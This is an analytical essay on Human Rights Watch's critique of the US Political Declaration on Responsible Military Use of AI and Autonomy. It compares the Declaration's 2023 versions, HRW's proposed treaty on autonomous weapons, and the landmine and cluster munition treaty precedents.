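# Human Rights Watch's Critique of the US Political Declaration on Military AI

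## The Declaration and Human Rights Watch's response

The US State Department's *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* is a list of voluntary guidelines for how armed forces should develop and use artificial intelligence (AI). The United States proposed it in February 2023, and dozens of states have endorsed it since. Human Rights Watch (HRW), an international non-governmental organisation, objects that the declaration leaves states free to build weapons that pick their own targets. HRW wants governments to negotiate a treaty on those weapons.

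### Autonomous weapons and existing law

An autonomous weapons system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. A person launches it, but sensors and software determine what it hits and when. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) includes among its examples Ukraine's Saker Scout drone and Israel's Harpy, a loitering munition, which circles over an area until it finds a target. A remotely piloted drone falls outside the definition if its pilot watches a video feed and fires the missile.

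International humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, governs these weapons like any others. Attackers must distinguish civilians from combatants, do everything feasible to verify that a target is military, and refrain from attacks expected to cause civilian harm that is excessive relative to the anticipated military advantage. They may not use a weapon whose effects they cannot limit as the law requires. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions also obliges its parties to review new weapons for legality. Human Rights Watch reads these duties as assuming that an attacker can foresee how a weapon will behave. The duties do not specify how much of the decision a human must make, and the debate over a new treaty starts from that gap.

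States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty that restricts particular weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. In 2016 the treaty's members set up a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) to hold the formal talks. The group works by consensus, so any one government can block a text. *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* (2023), a note from the American Society of International Law, says that the group produced guiding principles by 2019, then years of working papers without agreeing even on what "lethal autonomous weapons systems" means. A clear majority of states wanted a legally binding instrument (a treaty or protocol), but the United States preferred statements on how existing law applies.

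A state that breaks a treaty it has joined violates international law. A government endorses a political declaration by saying so in public, and if it later acts differently, other governments can complain but have no legal claim. Both sides agree that the Declaration is not legally binding. Steene and Jenks (2023) write in *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* that the text neither changes the obligations of endorsing states nor adds new ones. Both work for the US military establishment, and they wrote their commentary to promote the Declaration, which Shawn Steene helped to develop.

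### Where the Declaration came from

The State Department announced the Declaration in The Hague on 16 February 2023, the second day of the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). Reuters' *US issues declaration on responsible use of AI in the military* (2023) reported that Bonnie Jenkins, the under secretary of state for arms control, invited all states to join. The Netherlands organised the summit, with South Korea as co-host, and about 2,000 delegates attended, according to the Government of the Netherlands (2023).

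The summit also produced a "call to action" on military AI, which 57 governments backed, including China's. It is easy to confuse with the Declaration because the two came out on the same day and used similar language, and HRW later criticised them together. The Declaration had far less support at first. Depp (2024) points out in *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism* that no country besides the United States publicly signed on to the February text.

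Little in the Declaration was new to the Pentagon, which had published an AI strategy in 2018 and adopted five ethical principles in 2020: responsibility, equity, traceability, reliability and governability. NATO's 2021 principles closely resemble them. The American Society of International Law note describes the Declaration as a way to extend the Pentagon and NATO texts internationally.

The Declaration covers "military AI capabilities", a term that includes weapons and the software that helps commanders make decisions. Steene and Jenks explain that it also includes payroll, accounting, recruitment and intelligence processing. In written answers to the trade publication Breaking Defense in March 2023, the US State Department (2023) said this breadth was the main difference between the Declaration and the GGE talks, which deal only with weapons. It called the Declaration complementary to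 those talks but independent of them.

### The February and November texts

Vice President Kamala Harris announced the declaration's first endorsements on 1 November 2023. The endorsements were for a revised text, which AGORA (2023), a database of AI policy documents, dates to 9 November. The February text has twelve "best practices" and the November text has ten "measures". The table compares the two texts, following the order of the February practices in Inside Unmanned Systems' *State Department Issues Declaration on Military Use of AI and Autonomy*.

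| Subject | February text | November text |
|---|---|---|
| Legal compliance | "Effective steps", such as legal reviews, so that forces "only" use AI lawfully | "Appropriate steps"; no "only"; states should also consider using AI to protect civilians |
| Nuclear weapons | Human control and involvement in all actions critical to decisions on nuclear use | Nothing |
| Senior oversight | Senior officials oversee "all" high-consequence applications | Senior officials "effectively and appropriately" oversee them; no "all" |
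| Principles | States adopt, publish and implement principles for responsible use | Military organisations adopt and implement "these principles" |
| Care | Personnel exercise appropriate care, "including appropriate levels of human judgment" | Personnel exercise appropriate care |
| Bias | "Deliberate steps" to minimise unintended bias | "Proactive steps" |
| Auditing | Auditable methods, data sources, design procedures and documentation | The same, "transparent to and auditable by" a state's own defence personnel |
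| Training | Users and approvers understand a system's limits and can judge its use in context | The same, and training should reduce automation bias |
| Purpose | Explicit, well-defined uses | No change |
| Testing | Rigorous testing over the whole life cycle; monitoring of self-learning systems | The same, with monitoring as one possible method |
| Failure | Systems can detect unintended consequences, and people can switch them off | "Appropriate safeguards", with these abilities as examples |
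| Further talks | Continued discussion, including on exports | Moves to a separate list of commitments; no mention of exports |

Two of the deletions concern human control, the focus of HRW's critique. The first is the clause committing states to human control over the use of nuclear weapons. Depp attributes its removal to endorsing states that did not want to legitimise nuclear weapons by agreeing to constrain them, so the deletion is poor evidence that anyone wanted machines to make launch decisions. The United States had already made the same commitment in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review.

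The November text also dropped the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment". This is the standard in Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapon systems, and HRW had criticised it there because nobody had said what level was appropriate. Neither Depp nor Steene and Jenks explain why it disappeared from the Declaration. The November text still places military AI within a "responsible human chain of command and control" and still says trained users should make "context-informed judgments". But it no longer sets even a vague level of human judgment required for the use of a weapon.

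Smaller edits loosen the text further. The February preamble applied the practices "across the life cycle" of a system, while the November one applies them "at relevant stages". The February text called for engineers to build in an off switch, which became one example of a safeguard in November. The November preamble also adds a requirement that all military use of AI comply with applicable international law, where the February one referred only to IHL in armed conflict. The November text also adds lines on protecting civilians and on automation bias, the habit of trusting a machine's output too readily.

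The remaining changes are mostly in wording. Depp takes the change from "deliberate" to "proactive" steps as a sign that states should deal with bias before it appears. A more mundane explanation is possible, since Steene and Jenks quote the Pentagon using "deliberate steps" and NATO using "proactive steps". The definitions also changed slightly. In February, according to DefenseScoop's *US trying to get other countries to agree to eschew AI*, the tasks AI might perform included "taking action". The November list ends with "generating recommendations", and a separate sentence adds that AI could guide a physical system.

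Both versions also list what endorsing states "will" do, a firmer verb than the "should" of the practices. In February, as MeriTalk summarised it, they would carry out the practices, commit to them publicly, support similar efforts and bring in other countries. The November text has six such commitments. Endorsing states will:

- implement the measures;
- make their commitment public and release "appropriate information" on how they are implementing it;
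- support other efforts towards responsible and lawful use;
- keep discussing the subject among themselves;
- promote the measures, and refine or add to them;
- engage the rest of the world, without prejudice to talks elsewhere.

Depp counts the pledge to continue discussions among the deletions, but it is in the text, fourth on the list. The text creates no body to check whether states carry out the pledges, and each state decides for itself what information is appropriate.

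### What Human Rights Watch said, and when

HRW had been campaigning on autonomous weapons for a decade. Its November 2012 report, *Losing Humanity*, called for a pre-emptive ban on "fully autonomous weapons" (Human Rights Watch, 2012). HRW co-founded the Stop Killer Robots campaign that year and became its first coordinator for the public launch in London the following April (Human Rights Watch, 2013). HRW now seeks a treaty that would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest.

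Human Rights Watch (HRW) first mentioned the Declaration on 14 February 2023, two days before the launch, in a news release about Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon had revised in January. One sentence in the release notes that the United States recommends a political declaration on the responsible use of weapons with AI capabilities. Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic put out a version of the release with the same sentence. The same day, HRW published a long review of the Directive by Human Rights Watch (2023) and the clinic, which does not discuss the Declaration. The Directive is an internal policy that applies only to the US Department of Defense and deals only with weapons.

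On 16 February Mary Wareham, HRW's arms advocacy director, responded to the launch in two Twitter posts, which Gizmodo reproduced. In the first she wrote that this was no time to tinker with "flawed political declarations", which she said prepare the ground for "automated killing", and urged the United States to help negotiate new law. In the second she complained that Washington was presenting the Declaration as an interim step after opposing such law for a decade, and said this showed that the Pentagon was still in charge. Gizmodo also quoted her description of the US pursuit of autonomous weapons without binding rules as "a recipe for disaster", which comes from the release on the Directive.

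HRW's fullest statement on the Declaration followed on 6 March 2023, when Wareham addressed the GGE. Her speech was mainly about the need for a treaty and for a forum other than the CCW, and only a few sentences dealt with the Declaration. Human Rights Watch's *Statement to Convention on Conventional Weapons GGE Meeting* compares three documents from the preceding weeks: the Declaration, the call to action from The Hague, and the Belén Communiqué, in which nearly every Latin American and Caribbean country called for urgent treaty negotiations. Wareham judged the communiqué by far the strongest. She said that the US and Dutch texts accept the continued development and acquisition of autonomous weapons so long as this complies with existing law, processes and ethical principles, and that they could encourage more investment. She was harsher about voluntary measures in general, which she said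 may appeal to governments that oppose new law but want to look as though they are "doing something". She did not name the Declaration in this criticism, but it is plainly one of these measures.

HRW argues that the Declaration allows the development of autonomous weapons to continue under existing rules, creates no new law to prohibit or regulate them, and may speed their arrival.

Much of the wording in HRW's response predates the Declaration. The release of 14 February warned against tinkering with "incremental measures" and said that the Directive could facilitate the development of autonomous weapons. The review said that the Directive allowed development and acquisition to continue in accordance with existing law, Pentagon processes and ethical principles. Within three weeks HRW had applied all three points to the Declaration. This was reasonable given the Declaration's origins, but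 HRW does not seem to have published a clause-by-clause reading of the Declaration like the one it gave the Directive. HRW also described the Declaration as a text about weapons, although it covers other subjects too.

A Stop Killer Robots official called the Declaration "the most backwards position seen from any state, in years", according to the American Society of International Law note. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Plan for "Responsible Military Use of AI" Constructive but Inadequate* (2023) was milder, as its title suggests.

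All of HRW's 2023 statements respond to the February text. HRW appears not to have responded to the November text, so its view of the two deletions on human control is unknown.

Human Rights Watch (HRW) mentioned the Declaration again in a June 2026 briefing for informal UN exchanges on military AI in Geneva. It listed the Declaration, without specifying which version, alongside the outcome documents of the REAIM summits and a declaration from the 2025 AI summit in Paris. HRW credited these initiatives with raising awareness but criticized their "high-level and abstract language of 'responsibility'", which it says risks erasing duties that states already have and obscuring where they need new rules. Both the criticism and the subject differ from those of 2023. The briefing covers AI that helps people choose targets and estimate civilian harm, and excludes autonomous weapons, for which HRW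 still wants a separate treaty.

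## What the Declaration allows and what Human Rights Watch would prohibit

HRW's objection to the Declaration's content rests largely on Mary Wareham's claim, in its *Statement to Convention on Conventional Weapons GGE Meeting on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, that the US text accepts the development of autonomous weapons under existing rules. She was speaking about the February text, but the ten measures of the November text, lettered A to J, are the better test of her claim because states endorsed that version.

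### What the measures require

Under measure B, states should take "appropriate steps, such as legal reviews", so that their forces use military AI lawfully. Steene and Jenks explain that legal reviews are only an example, and that training in the law of war or a system for reporting violations could also count. A state with no treaty duty to review new weapons might do more under this measure than the law requires, but endorsing the Declaration does not make any lawful weapon unlawful.

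What the Declaration allows therefore depends largely on what existing law prohibits, and the United States thinks the law prohibits fairly little. In 2023, it and six allies submitted draft articles to the GGE that would bar states from designing autonomous weapons to target civilians, to cause civilian harm that would invariably be excessive, or to carry out attacks for which commanders and operators would not be responsible. It repeated these limits in a 2024 submission to the UN Secretary-General. A weapon that finds and kills enemy soldiers on its own could comply with all three.

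Several other measures concern procedure. Under measure C, senior officials should oversee the development and deployment of AI with "high-consequence applications". Steene and Jenks cite the reviews that the Pentagon requires before developing an autonomous weapon and again before fielding it as an example. Measure C does not specify what those officials should reject. Measure E calls for "appropriate care". Measure G calls for training so that the people who use or approve a system understand its limits and do not simply trust its output.

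Measures H, I and J are engineering rules. A system should have explicit, well-defined uses, be rigorously tested for them, and have safeguards against failure. Steene and Jenks would scale the testing and safeguards to the damage a failure could do. These rules are sensible, and following them would probably reduce accidental killings, but they address only systems that go wrong. Measure J's safeguards, for instance, include deactivating systems that "demonstrate unintended behavior". A weapon that reliably attacks what its designers intended satisfies all three measures, but HRW objects to some weapons that work as intended.

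Wareham's description was accurate, and it fits the November text as well as the February one, though the word "accept" is slightly imprecise because the November text never mentions autonomous weapons by name. Her reading is also consistent with the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, which notes that US policy does not prohibit developing or using autonomous weapons.

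### What Human Rights Watch wants instead

HRW's proposed treaty has three elements, which Human Rights Watch set out in its review of Directive 3000.09 and Wareham repeated to the GGE. States would:

- prohibit weapons that by their nature select and engage targets without meaningful human control;
- prohibit autonomous weapons that target people;
- regulate all other autonomous weapons, so that nobody can use them without meaningful human control.

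Both prohibitions would cover development and production as well as use. The treaty would ban any weapon that could not be used under a person's meaningful control, and would allow armed forces to use other weapons only in ways that preserve that control. The ban on targeting people would apply whether or not a person had meaningful control.

HRW has partly explained what control involves. Human Rights Watch (2025) agreed that "absolute human control is not required", so a person need not steer the weapon throughout. But a kill switch helps only if the operator has time to use it. Someone should also exercise control at the time of the attack rather than long before, because nobody can weigh civilian harm against military advantage without knowing the situation at that moment.

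In Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a statement of 1 September, Bonnie Docherty endorsed a list of components from the GGE's draft text that included a responsible chain of command, limits on the type of target and on the time, area and scale of an operation, a guarantee that only a human can change the targets or the mission, and the ability to deactivate the weapon. The Declaration has counterparts to the chain of command and the ability to deactivate, but nothing on area, duration or type of target.

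### Three hypothetical weapons

The three weapons below illustrate the differences. Neither HRW nor the US government has taken a position on these exact examples.

Some warship guns, such as the Phalanx, can shoot down incoming missiles without anyone approving each shot once the crew switches them on. The United States says that armed forces have used such systems for decades without controversy. A state that endorses the Declaration could deploy such a gun after reviewing it, testing it and training the crew.

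HRW would probably allow it too. The gun fires at objects, over a small area, for a short time, and the crew activates it because an attack is under way. HRW's review says that the Pentagon's exemption from senior review for local defence against such attacks "may be legitimate". The kill switch is harder to rely on because, as Singapore's delegate pointed out in the automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a human is unlikely to be able to intervene meaningfully when threats arrive in seconds. The crew instead exercises control when it decides to switch the gun on. HRW's requirement of control at the time of attack would be much harder to meet if the crew left the gun on automatic for a month-long patrol.

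Suppose a munition circles over 400 square kilometres for six hours and attacks anything its software classifies as a military vehicle. It has a well-defined use, so measure H does not rule it out. Its makers can test how often it mistakes a bus for a troop carrier, and its operators can learn the error rate. The Declaration does not limit the area it covers or how long it flies. IHL still applies, and under the US draft articles a soldier who relies on such a weapon must do so in good faith and with due diligence, taking account of how well it is likely to perform, the alternatives and the urgency of the situation. The endorsing state's own armed forces would decide whether a particular use is lawful, and a commander might reasonably conclude that the munition is lawful over empty desert but not over a town.

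HRW's scheme would probably prohibit the munition, because whoever launched it cannot know who will be standing beside a vehicle that it finds five hours later. HRW also distrusts the argument that such a weapon would be safe in a desert. In its 2025 statement, it recalls that proponents of cluster munitions often made the same argument about using them against tanks in a desert, and that states then repeatedly used them in cities and towns. If the search were limited to one square kilometre and ten minutes, with an operator watching, HRW might want the munition regulated rather than banned. HRW has not said where between those two versions the ban should begin.

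The GGE's draft did not settle this either. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) told the same session that the proposed measures set no precise limit on area or time. The ICRC wanted autonomous weapons restricted, at a minimum, to targets that are military by nature. The munition could then attack tanks but not ordinary trucks, which become lawful targets only through their use. This rule is more definite than "meaningful human control", but it does not limit area or time.

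The last weapon is a drone that patrols a strip of land and fires at any person whose heat signature, movements and rifle-shaped object match a stored profile. A state that endorsed the Declaration could deploy it if the state's lawyers concluded that the drone could distinguish fighters from civilians in that place. The Declaration's measure on unintended bias would give the state a reason to check whether the profile worked worse for some groups than for others. HRW would prohibit the drone regardless of its accuracy or the size of its patrol area.

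HRW gives several reasons for this. Human Rights Watch (2024) argued that a machine could not read the subtle cues that show whether a person is a real threat. Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) adds algorithmic bias and the loss of human dignity. Better sensors and software could weaken the arguments about cues and bias. The United States already contends that "smart" weapons can spare civilians, and that new bans would leave armies using "dumb" ones. The argument from dignity holds even if the drone makes fewer mistakes than a frightened sentry. Someone who rejects the dignity argument will find an absolute ban hard to justify on accuracy alone.

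This ban is the clearest of HRW's three elements, but it may not cover attacks on occupied military vehicles. HRW's review distinguishes "anti-personnel" from "anti-materiel" systems, which suggests that a tank counts as an object even with a crew inside. If so, the ban would protect a soldier on foot from an autonomous weapon but not a soldier in a troop carrier, who would have to rely on the control requirement.

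### Judgment and control

The vehicle case depends on how much human involvement is enough, and the two sides use different terms for it. HRW wants meaningful human control, while the Pentagon's Directive requires weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". HRW criticized that phrase in its review of the Directive, so the criticism applies to the Declaration only by extension. It applies even less directly to the November text, which dropped the phrase.

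HRW's central complaint is that the Directive doesn't specify the appropriate level of human judgment or who decides on it. HRW also didn't think that the Pentagon's senior reviews made up for this, because officials can waive them "in cases of urgent military need". HRW's review of the Directive cites a Pentagon spokesperson who reportedly said in 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to go through a senior review. Congress has since required the Pentagon to report any waiver, according to the Congressional Research Service.

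The review also objects that the 2023 revision deleted several references to "control". Its example is fairly weak, because the 2012 Directive's aim of minimising failures that could lead to "loss of control of the system to unauthorized parties" concerns hackers rather than who chooses targets. The Pentagon's explanation is better evidence for HRW. An official said the word had raised questions about how control differs from judgment, and that it was "cleaner" to remove it and focus on judgment.

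The review also wrongly criticizes the revised definition of an "unintended engagement" for covering only attacks on the wrong target and leaving out other harm to civilians. HRW quoted the definition without its final clause, which includes "unacceptable levels of collateral damage". The full definition appears in the United States' 2024 submission.

HRW prefers "control" because, in its view, the word covers both the mental judgment and the physical act. Stop Killer Robots' *Key Elements of a Treaty on Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2020), which HRW and the Harvard clinic prepared, describes "control" as "stronger and broader" than "judgment". The paper uses "meaningful" to exclude superficial control, and describes the word as less dependent on context than "appropriate".

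The United States replies that a person can have control without exercising judgment. Its 2024 submission describes an operator who controls every aspect of a weapon but reflexively presses a button to approve each strike it recommends, and so exercises little or no judgment. Conversely, a machine that takes control away from a person can carry out that person's intentions better. For example, a US Air Force system takes control of an aircraft that is about to hit the ground and returns it to the pilot once the danger has passed. The United States also says it left the word "appropriate" flexible on purpose, because the right amount of human involvement differs between weapons and situations.

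US diplomats have kept to this position. The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026), by Gerald Mako and Aasim Al-Thani, reports that they told the GGE in March 2025 and March 2026 that IHL does not require a fixed standard of human control, and that such a standard could needlessly restrict legitimate capabilities. The draft under discussion at the 2026 session called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The United States rejected "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead. Varella (2026), writing for a peace organisation in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*, reported that many delegations thought this too weak.

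HRW added "meaningful" precisely to exclude people like the button-presser, so that example, though a good one, does not count against HRW. On the law, the ICRC takes a position between HRW and the United States. It told the GGE that IHL does not necessarily require direct control over the weapon itself, which supports the United States. It also said that IHL requires people to keep control over a weapon's effects in each attack, which is close to what HRW means.

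The two sides could probably settle much of their disagreement over wording. HRW said in January 2026 that the characterisation matters more than the term. The harder disagreement is over whether a weapon should be unlawful in all settings if human involvement falls below some minimum. HRW wants such a minimum, though it has not fully defined one, while the United States opposes it and leaves the amount of human involvement to commanders. Mako and Al-Thani, who explain the US position with some sympathy, doubt that flexible judgment would last through a large war. They think the US standard could become a formality without firmer safeguards, such as minimum review procedures.

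### Scope and the language of "responsibility"

The US government also responds to HRW that the Declaration covers all military AI and complements the weapons talks rather than replacing them. Breaking Defense (2023) described a US fear that a treaty would hamper useful weapons in the countries that obeyed it and ignore the dangers of faulty algorithms elsewhere in the military.

This is a reasonable explanation of why the Declaration contains no ban. It is a weaker defence of the measures, which also apply to weapons and are vaguer because they are so broad. For example, the clause on bias refers only to "unintended" bias. Steene and Jenks say this is because a state may want some bias, as in software for military promotions that favours air defence officers, but the same wording also applies to drones that select which people to shoot.

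Human Rights Watch (HRW) took up the wider subject in its June 2026 briefing on software that recommends targets to people. The briefing's main example is Lavender, an Israeli system that reportedly flagged tens of thousands of people in Gaza as suspected members of armed groups. Intelligence officers reportedly spent about 20 seconds on each name, often checking only that the target was male. Because an officer approved each strike, Lavender was not an autonomous weapon, and HRW's three treaty elements would not have covered it.

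The briefing argues that armies are adopting such tools faster than anyone can test them, and that the tools weaken the human judgment they should support because people defer to the machine and often cannot see how it reached its answer. Speed makes this worse. IHL requires attackers to take feasible precautions, and what is feasible depends partly on the time available. HRW argues that an army that chooses a faster method of attack cannot use lack of time to excuse skipping precautions.

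HRW therefore called for an immediate moratorium on using any AI system "as the basis for targeting decisions" until states had ensured, among other things, that people keep meaningful control at a speed and scale they can mentally handle. "Basis" is another undefined threshold. It plainly covers Lavender as reported, but it is unclear whether it covers software that sorts drone footage for an analyst who then investigates for a week.

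The HRW briefing warns that the imprecise language of "responsibility" may erase existing duties, which is only partly true of the Declaration. HRW cited no clause, and the Declaration says that military AI "must be in compliance with applicable international law". But measure B makes one duty less clear. Parties to Additional Protocol I must review new weapons, while the Declaration presents legal review as an example of a step that states "should" take.

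The Declaration's broad scope was a strength that HRW overlooked in 2023, when it treated the Declaration as a text about weapons. In November of that year, five months before the press reported on Lavender, the endorsing states agreed to train their personnel against automation bias. But training would not have helped much if officers had 20 seconds per name, and the Declaration sets no minimum review time or limit on the number of targets. HRW's proposed moratorium directly addresses that problem. Yet in the same briefing, HRW also asks states to develop "common good practices" on testing, legal reviews and auditing, which the Declaration's measures already include.

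## Whether voluntary commitments help or hinder a treaty

HRW also objects to the Declaration's legal form and expects the Declaration to do harm. This part of its case consists of four claims, which it made in two statements to the GGE in 2023:

- The danger of autonomous weapons calls for obligations to which others can hold states. Bonnie Docherty argued this in May 2023, in Human Rights Watch's *General Statement to the Convention on Conventional Weapons GGE Meeting*.
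- A treaty can also influence states that do not join it, by setting norms and stigmatising weapons. Docherty said this in the same statement, which does not mention the Declaration.
- Voluntary measures let governments that oppose new law appear to be acting. Mary Wareham said this in March 2023 about voluntary measures in general.
- Accepting autonomous weapons that follow existing rules could encourage investment in them. Wareham said this about the Declaration and the Dutch call to action in particular.

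Docherty's claims are about how treaties work, so they can be tested against the history of other treaties. Wareham's claims amount to predictions, and she described greater investment only as something HRW feared. She did not say outright that voluntary measures delay a treaty, though her complaint would matter little if they didn't.

HRW held this view before the Declaration existed. In December 2021, Gerry Simpson told CCW members in HRW's *General Statement to the Convention on Conventional Weapons Sixth Review Conference* that codes of conduct and collections of best practice would "only pave the way" for widespread development and use of autonomous weapons. Wareham used the same phrase about voluntary measures in 2023. In November 2024, she said in HRW's *Statement to Convention on Conventional Weapons Annual Meeting Discussion* that the time for such measures "has passed". HRW would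 probably have objected to the Declaration even if it had been better drafted.

In *An Agenda for Action* (2022), a report written with the Harvard clinic, Human Rights Watch conceded that a US-led set of principles and a manual on existing law proposed by Britain "might help shape and standardize military and state practice". But it said they would also legitimise any autonomous weapon that followed the guidelines.

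### The US case against negotiating

The State Department told Breaking Defense in March 2023 that it opposed treaty talks because governments in the UN Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) still disagreed about which weapons they were discussing and what problem they were trying to solve. The department thought negotiations on that basis would probably fail and that starting them would be irresponsible. It wanted the GGE to work out what international humanitarian law requires of autonomous weapons, since states already agreed that the law applies.

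The United States and five allies had already proposed principles and good practices for this purpose. The department said that armed forces could apply them immediately, and that drafting a treaty responsibly would require the same work first. It therefore asked governments that wanted a treaty to support the proposal, even if only as an "intermediate step".

The department did not call the Declaration an interim step, although Wareham had complained in February that Washington was presenting it as one. The department called it a "foundation" for dialogue on responsible military use of AI, with the goal of an international consensus on norms. The Declaration may well be a first step towards that consensus, but it does not commit endorsing states to any further move towards a treaty.

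The department was right that states disagreed, but its prediction that negotiations would fail was less impartial, because the United States could cause that failure by withholding consensus. In 2021, Simpson had named the United States, Russia, India and Israel among the main states blocking progress.

HRW made a similar forecast in its 2022 report, which called the adoption of a binding CCW protocol "unrealistic" at the time. But HRW concluded that governments wanting a treaty should negotiate one elsewhere. It said most states already agreed on a combination of prohibitions and regulations, and those that disagreed could stay out and join later. The US argument that states disagree fundamentally is much weaker against such talks.

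The argument that voluntary commitments lay the groundwork for a treaty is stronger, and Human Rights Watch's own research supports it. *New Weapons, Proven Precedent* treats existing law and non-binding AI principles as models for the elements of a treaty. Drafters could similarly borrow the Declaration's language on training or testing, but they would have to look elsewhere for a rule on human control.

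### Other campaigners' reactions

The Arms Control Association, a US non-governmental organisation, took an intermediate view. On the day of the launch, it called the Declaration a "positive signal" but an inadequate response to the danger. Michael Klare, a senior fellow there, described the principles as "comprehensive and commendable", but objected that any state, including the United States, could endorse them, claim to be following them and then "violate them with impunity". The association's director, Daryl Kimball, urged Washington to support negotiations on autonomous weapons. Klare's objection is close to HRW's argument about accountability, but the association did not say that the Declaration would make a treaty less likely or increase investment.

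Stop Killer Robots' *USA announces feeble Political Declaration* (2023) was harsher. It ranked the commitments among the weakest that any state had proposed in the UN talks and compared them to Russia's proposal, which also offered no new rules. It called the Declaration a "significant step backwards" from the allied proposal, which accepted that states must prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate others. The Declaration does contain less on weapons than the allied proposal, but the State Department said it would keep promoting that proposal in the GGE, so the Declaration did not replace it.

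The campaign also complained that the United States presented the Declaration at the summit's closing ceremony, when participants could no longer discuss it properly, and a week before the Costa Rica conference that produced the Belén Communiqué. Shannon Bugos of the Arms Control Association likewise traced the Declaration's motivation to the GGE, where many states were calling for a ban. Neither organisation cited evidence from inside the US government, and a summit on military AI was an obvious place to launch the Declaration.

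### The landmine and cluster munition treaties

HRW's evidence that states can do better comes mainly from the treaties banning antipersonnel landmines and cluster munitions (weapons that scatter many small bomblets). Its 2022 report describes how each treaty followed a failure in the CCW. In the mid-1990s CCW members tightened the rules on landmines but did not ban them. In October 1996 Canada hosted 75 governments that favoured a ban, and its foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, challenged them to return by the end of 1997 to sign a treaty. Fourteen months later, 121 states signed one.

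Norway did the same for cluster munitions after CCW states declined to start negotiations in 2006. In February 2007, 46 states meeting in Oslo endorsed the goal of a ban, and 107 states adopted the treaty in Dublin 15 months later. In both cases the rules allowed a two-thirds majority to decide matters of substance, so no single government had a veto, although the negotiators never needed to vote.

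The landmine and cluster munition processes also used political declarations. Governments could participate fully in the final landmine negotiations only if they had signed the Brussels Declaration, which committed them to negotiating a treaty by the end of 1997. Declarations agreed in Oslo and Wellington played a similar role for cluster munitions. HRW's precedents are therefore evidence against a general rule that voluntary commitments hinder treaties. These commitments helped because governments promised to negotiate a ban by a deadline, and the US-led Declaration contains no such promise. The Belén Communiqué is closer to the landmine and cluster munition declarations because it calls for urgent negotiations.

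China, Russia and the United States have not joined the treaties banning landmines and cluster munitions. Human Rights Watch (HRW) argues that treaties without these countries can still be strong and can influence them from outside. HRW (2024) credited the landmine treaty with the destruction of more than 55 million mines. Mines Action Canada reports that members of the cluster munition treaty have destroyed 1.49 million cluster munitions, and that no member is confirmed to have used, produced or transferred them since joining.

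The evidence on non-members is mixed. HRW credited the landmine treaty with a fall in mine production and a virtual end to transfers, and said in 2022 that many of the 47 non-members with cluster munitions were phasing them out. The United States showed considerable restraint over mines. Abramson (2026) writes in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* that the country produced no new mines, used them in only one incident, in Afghanistan in 2002, and transferred none until the Biden administration sent some to Ukraine in 2024. It is hard to know how much the treaty contributed to this, because President Clinton had championed a ban before the treaty existed. The restraint was also easy to reverse. In December 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth rescinded the limits on where US forces could use mines.

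Restraint over cluster munitions has weakened too. Human Rights Watch (2025) counted at least seven US announcements of transfers to Ukraine between July 2023 and October 2024, while Russia used old stocks and new models there. Handicap International (2026) reports that Israel signed a three-year contract in September 2025 to make cluster munitions for the United States. A June 2026 review document from the Convention on Cluster Munitions (2026) acknowledges that use, transfer and production by non-members have increased.

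In March 2025, Lithuania became the first country to withdraw from the cluster munition treaty. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland then left the landmine treaty, citing the threat from Russia. Abramson reports that Finland, Lithuania and Poland plan to produce mines again. Few countries have left the landmine treaty, and 162 remain, according to ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026). But those that left are among the countries that think they are most likely to need the weapons, and a treaty on autonomous weapons would face the same pressure.

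Ukraine's case is the best test of HRW's claim about accountability. In July 2025 Ukraine, a member of the landmine treaty, announced that it was suspending the treaty's operation. The other members replied that the treaty does not allow suspension, and a country at war may not withdraw either. They could insist that Ukraine was still bound by a specific obligation, which nobody could do to a state that ignored the Declaration. But they could not make Ukraine comply, and researchers for the International Campaign to Ban Landmines found that it had been using mines.

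On accountability, the United States argues that IHL already binds every state, so an army that uses an autonomous weapon unlawfully is already violating its obligations. This argument works for an attack on civilians, but less well for a weapon that operates with hardly any human involvement, because the law is unclear about how much is required. A treaty could set a specific legal requirement, which the voluntary Declaration cannot do.

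The third precedent in HRW's 2022 report is the 2017 treaty prohibiting nuclear weapons. It may be the closest of the three because the main military powers consider these weapons vital. No nuclear-armed state took part in the negotiations. HRW says their absence made it easier to agree on strong rules and that the treaty has strengthened norms, but it does not credit the treaty with reducing nuclear arsenals.

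### Weapons that are largely software

Members of the landmine and cluster munition treaties report regularly to the UN Secretary-General, but reports about the software in autonomous weapons would be much harder to check. A government that gives up landmines can count them and destroy them in front of witnesses, while a weapon's autonomy may be only a setting. The same drone could wait for a pilot's approval one day and, after a software update, attack on its own the next. Investigators might learn little from the wreckage about who or what chose the target. A government could also say it had deleted the software but keep a copy.

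Campaigners would also have less evidence of harm to show the public. Landmine survivors lobbied governments in person, and Norway began its push on cluster munitions months after Israel had used them widely in Lebanon. HRW wants rules on autonomous weapons before their use becomes common. This is sensible, but HRW then has to persuade governments more with predictions of harm than with a long record of casualties.

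The comparison with antipersonnel mines is closest for HRW's proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people. A mine explodes when its victim steps on it, without a soldier deciding at that moment to kill them. Someone who finds this abhorrent may well feel the same about a drone that shoots at heat signatures. The comparison is weaker for "meaningful human control", because governments and campaigners will find it hard to stigmatise violations if they cannot agree on what counts as a violation.

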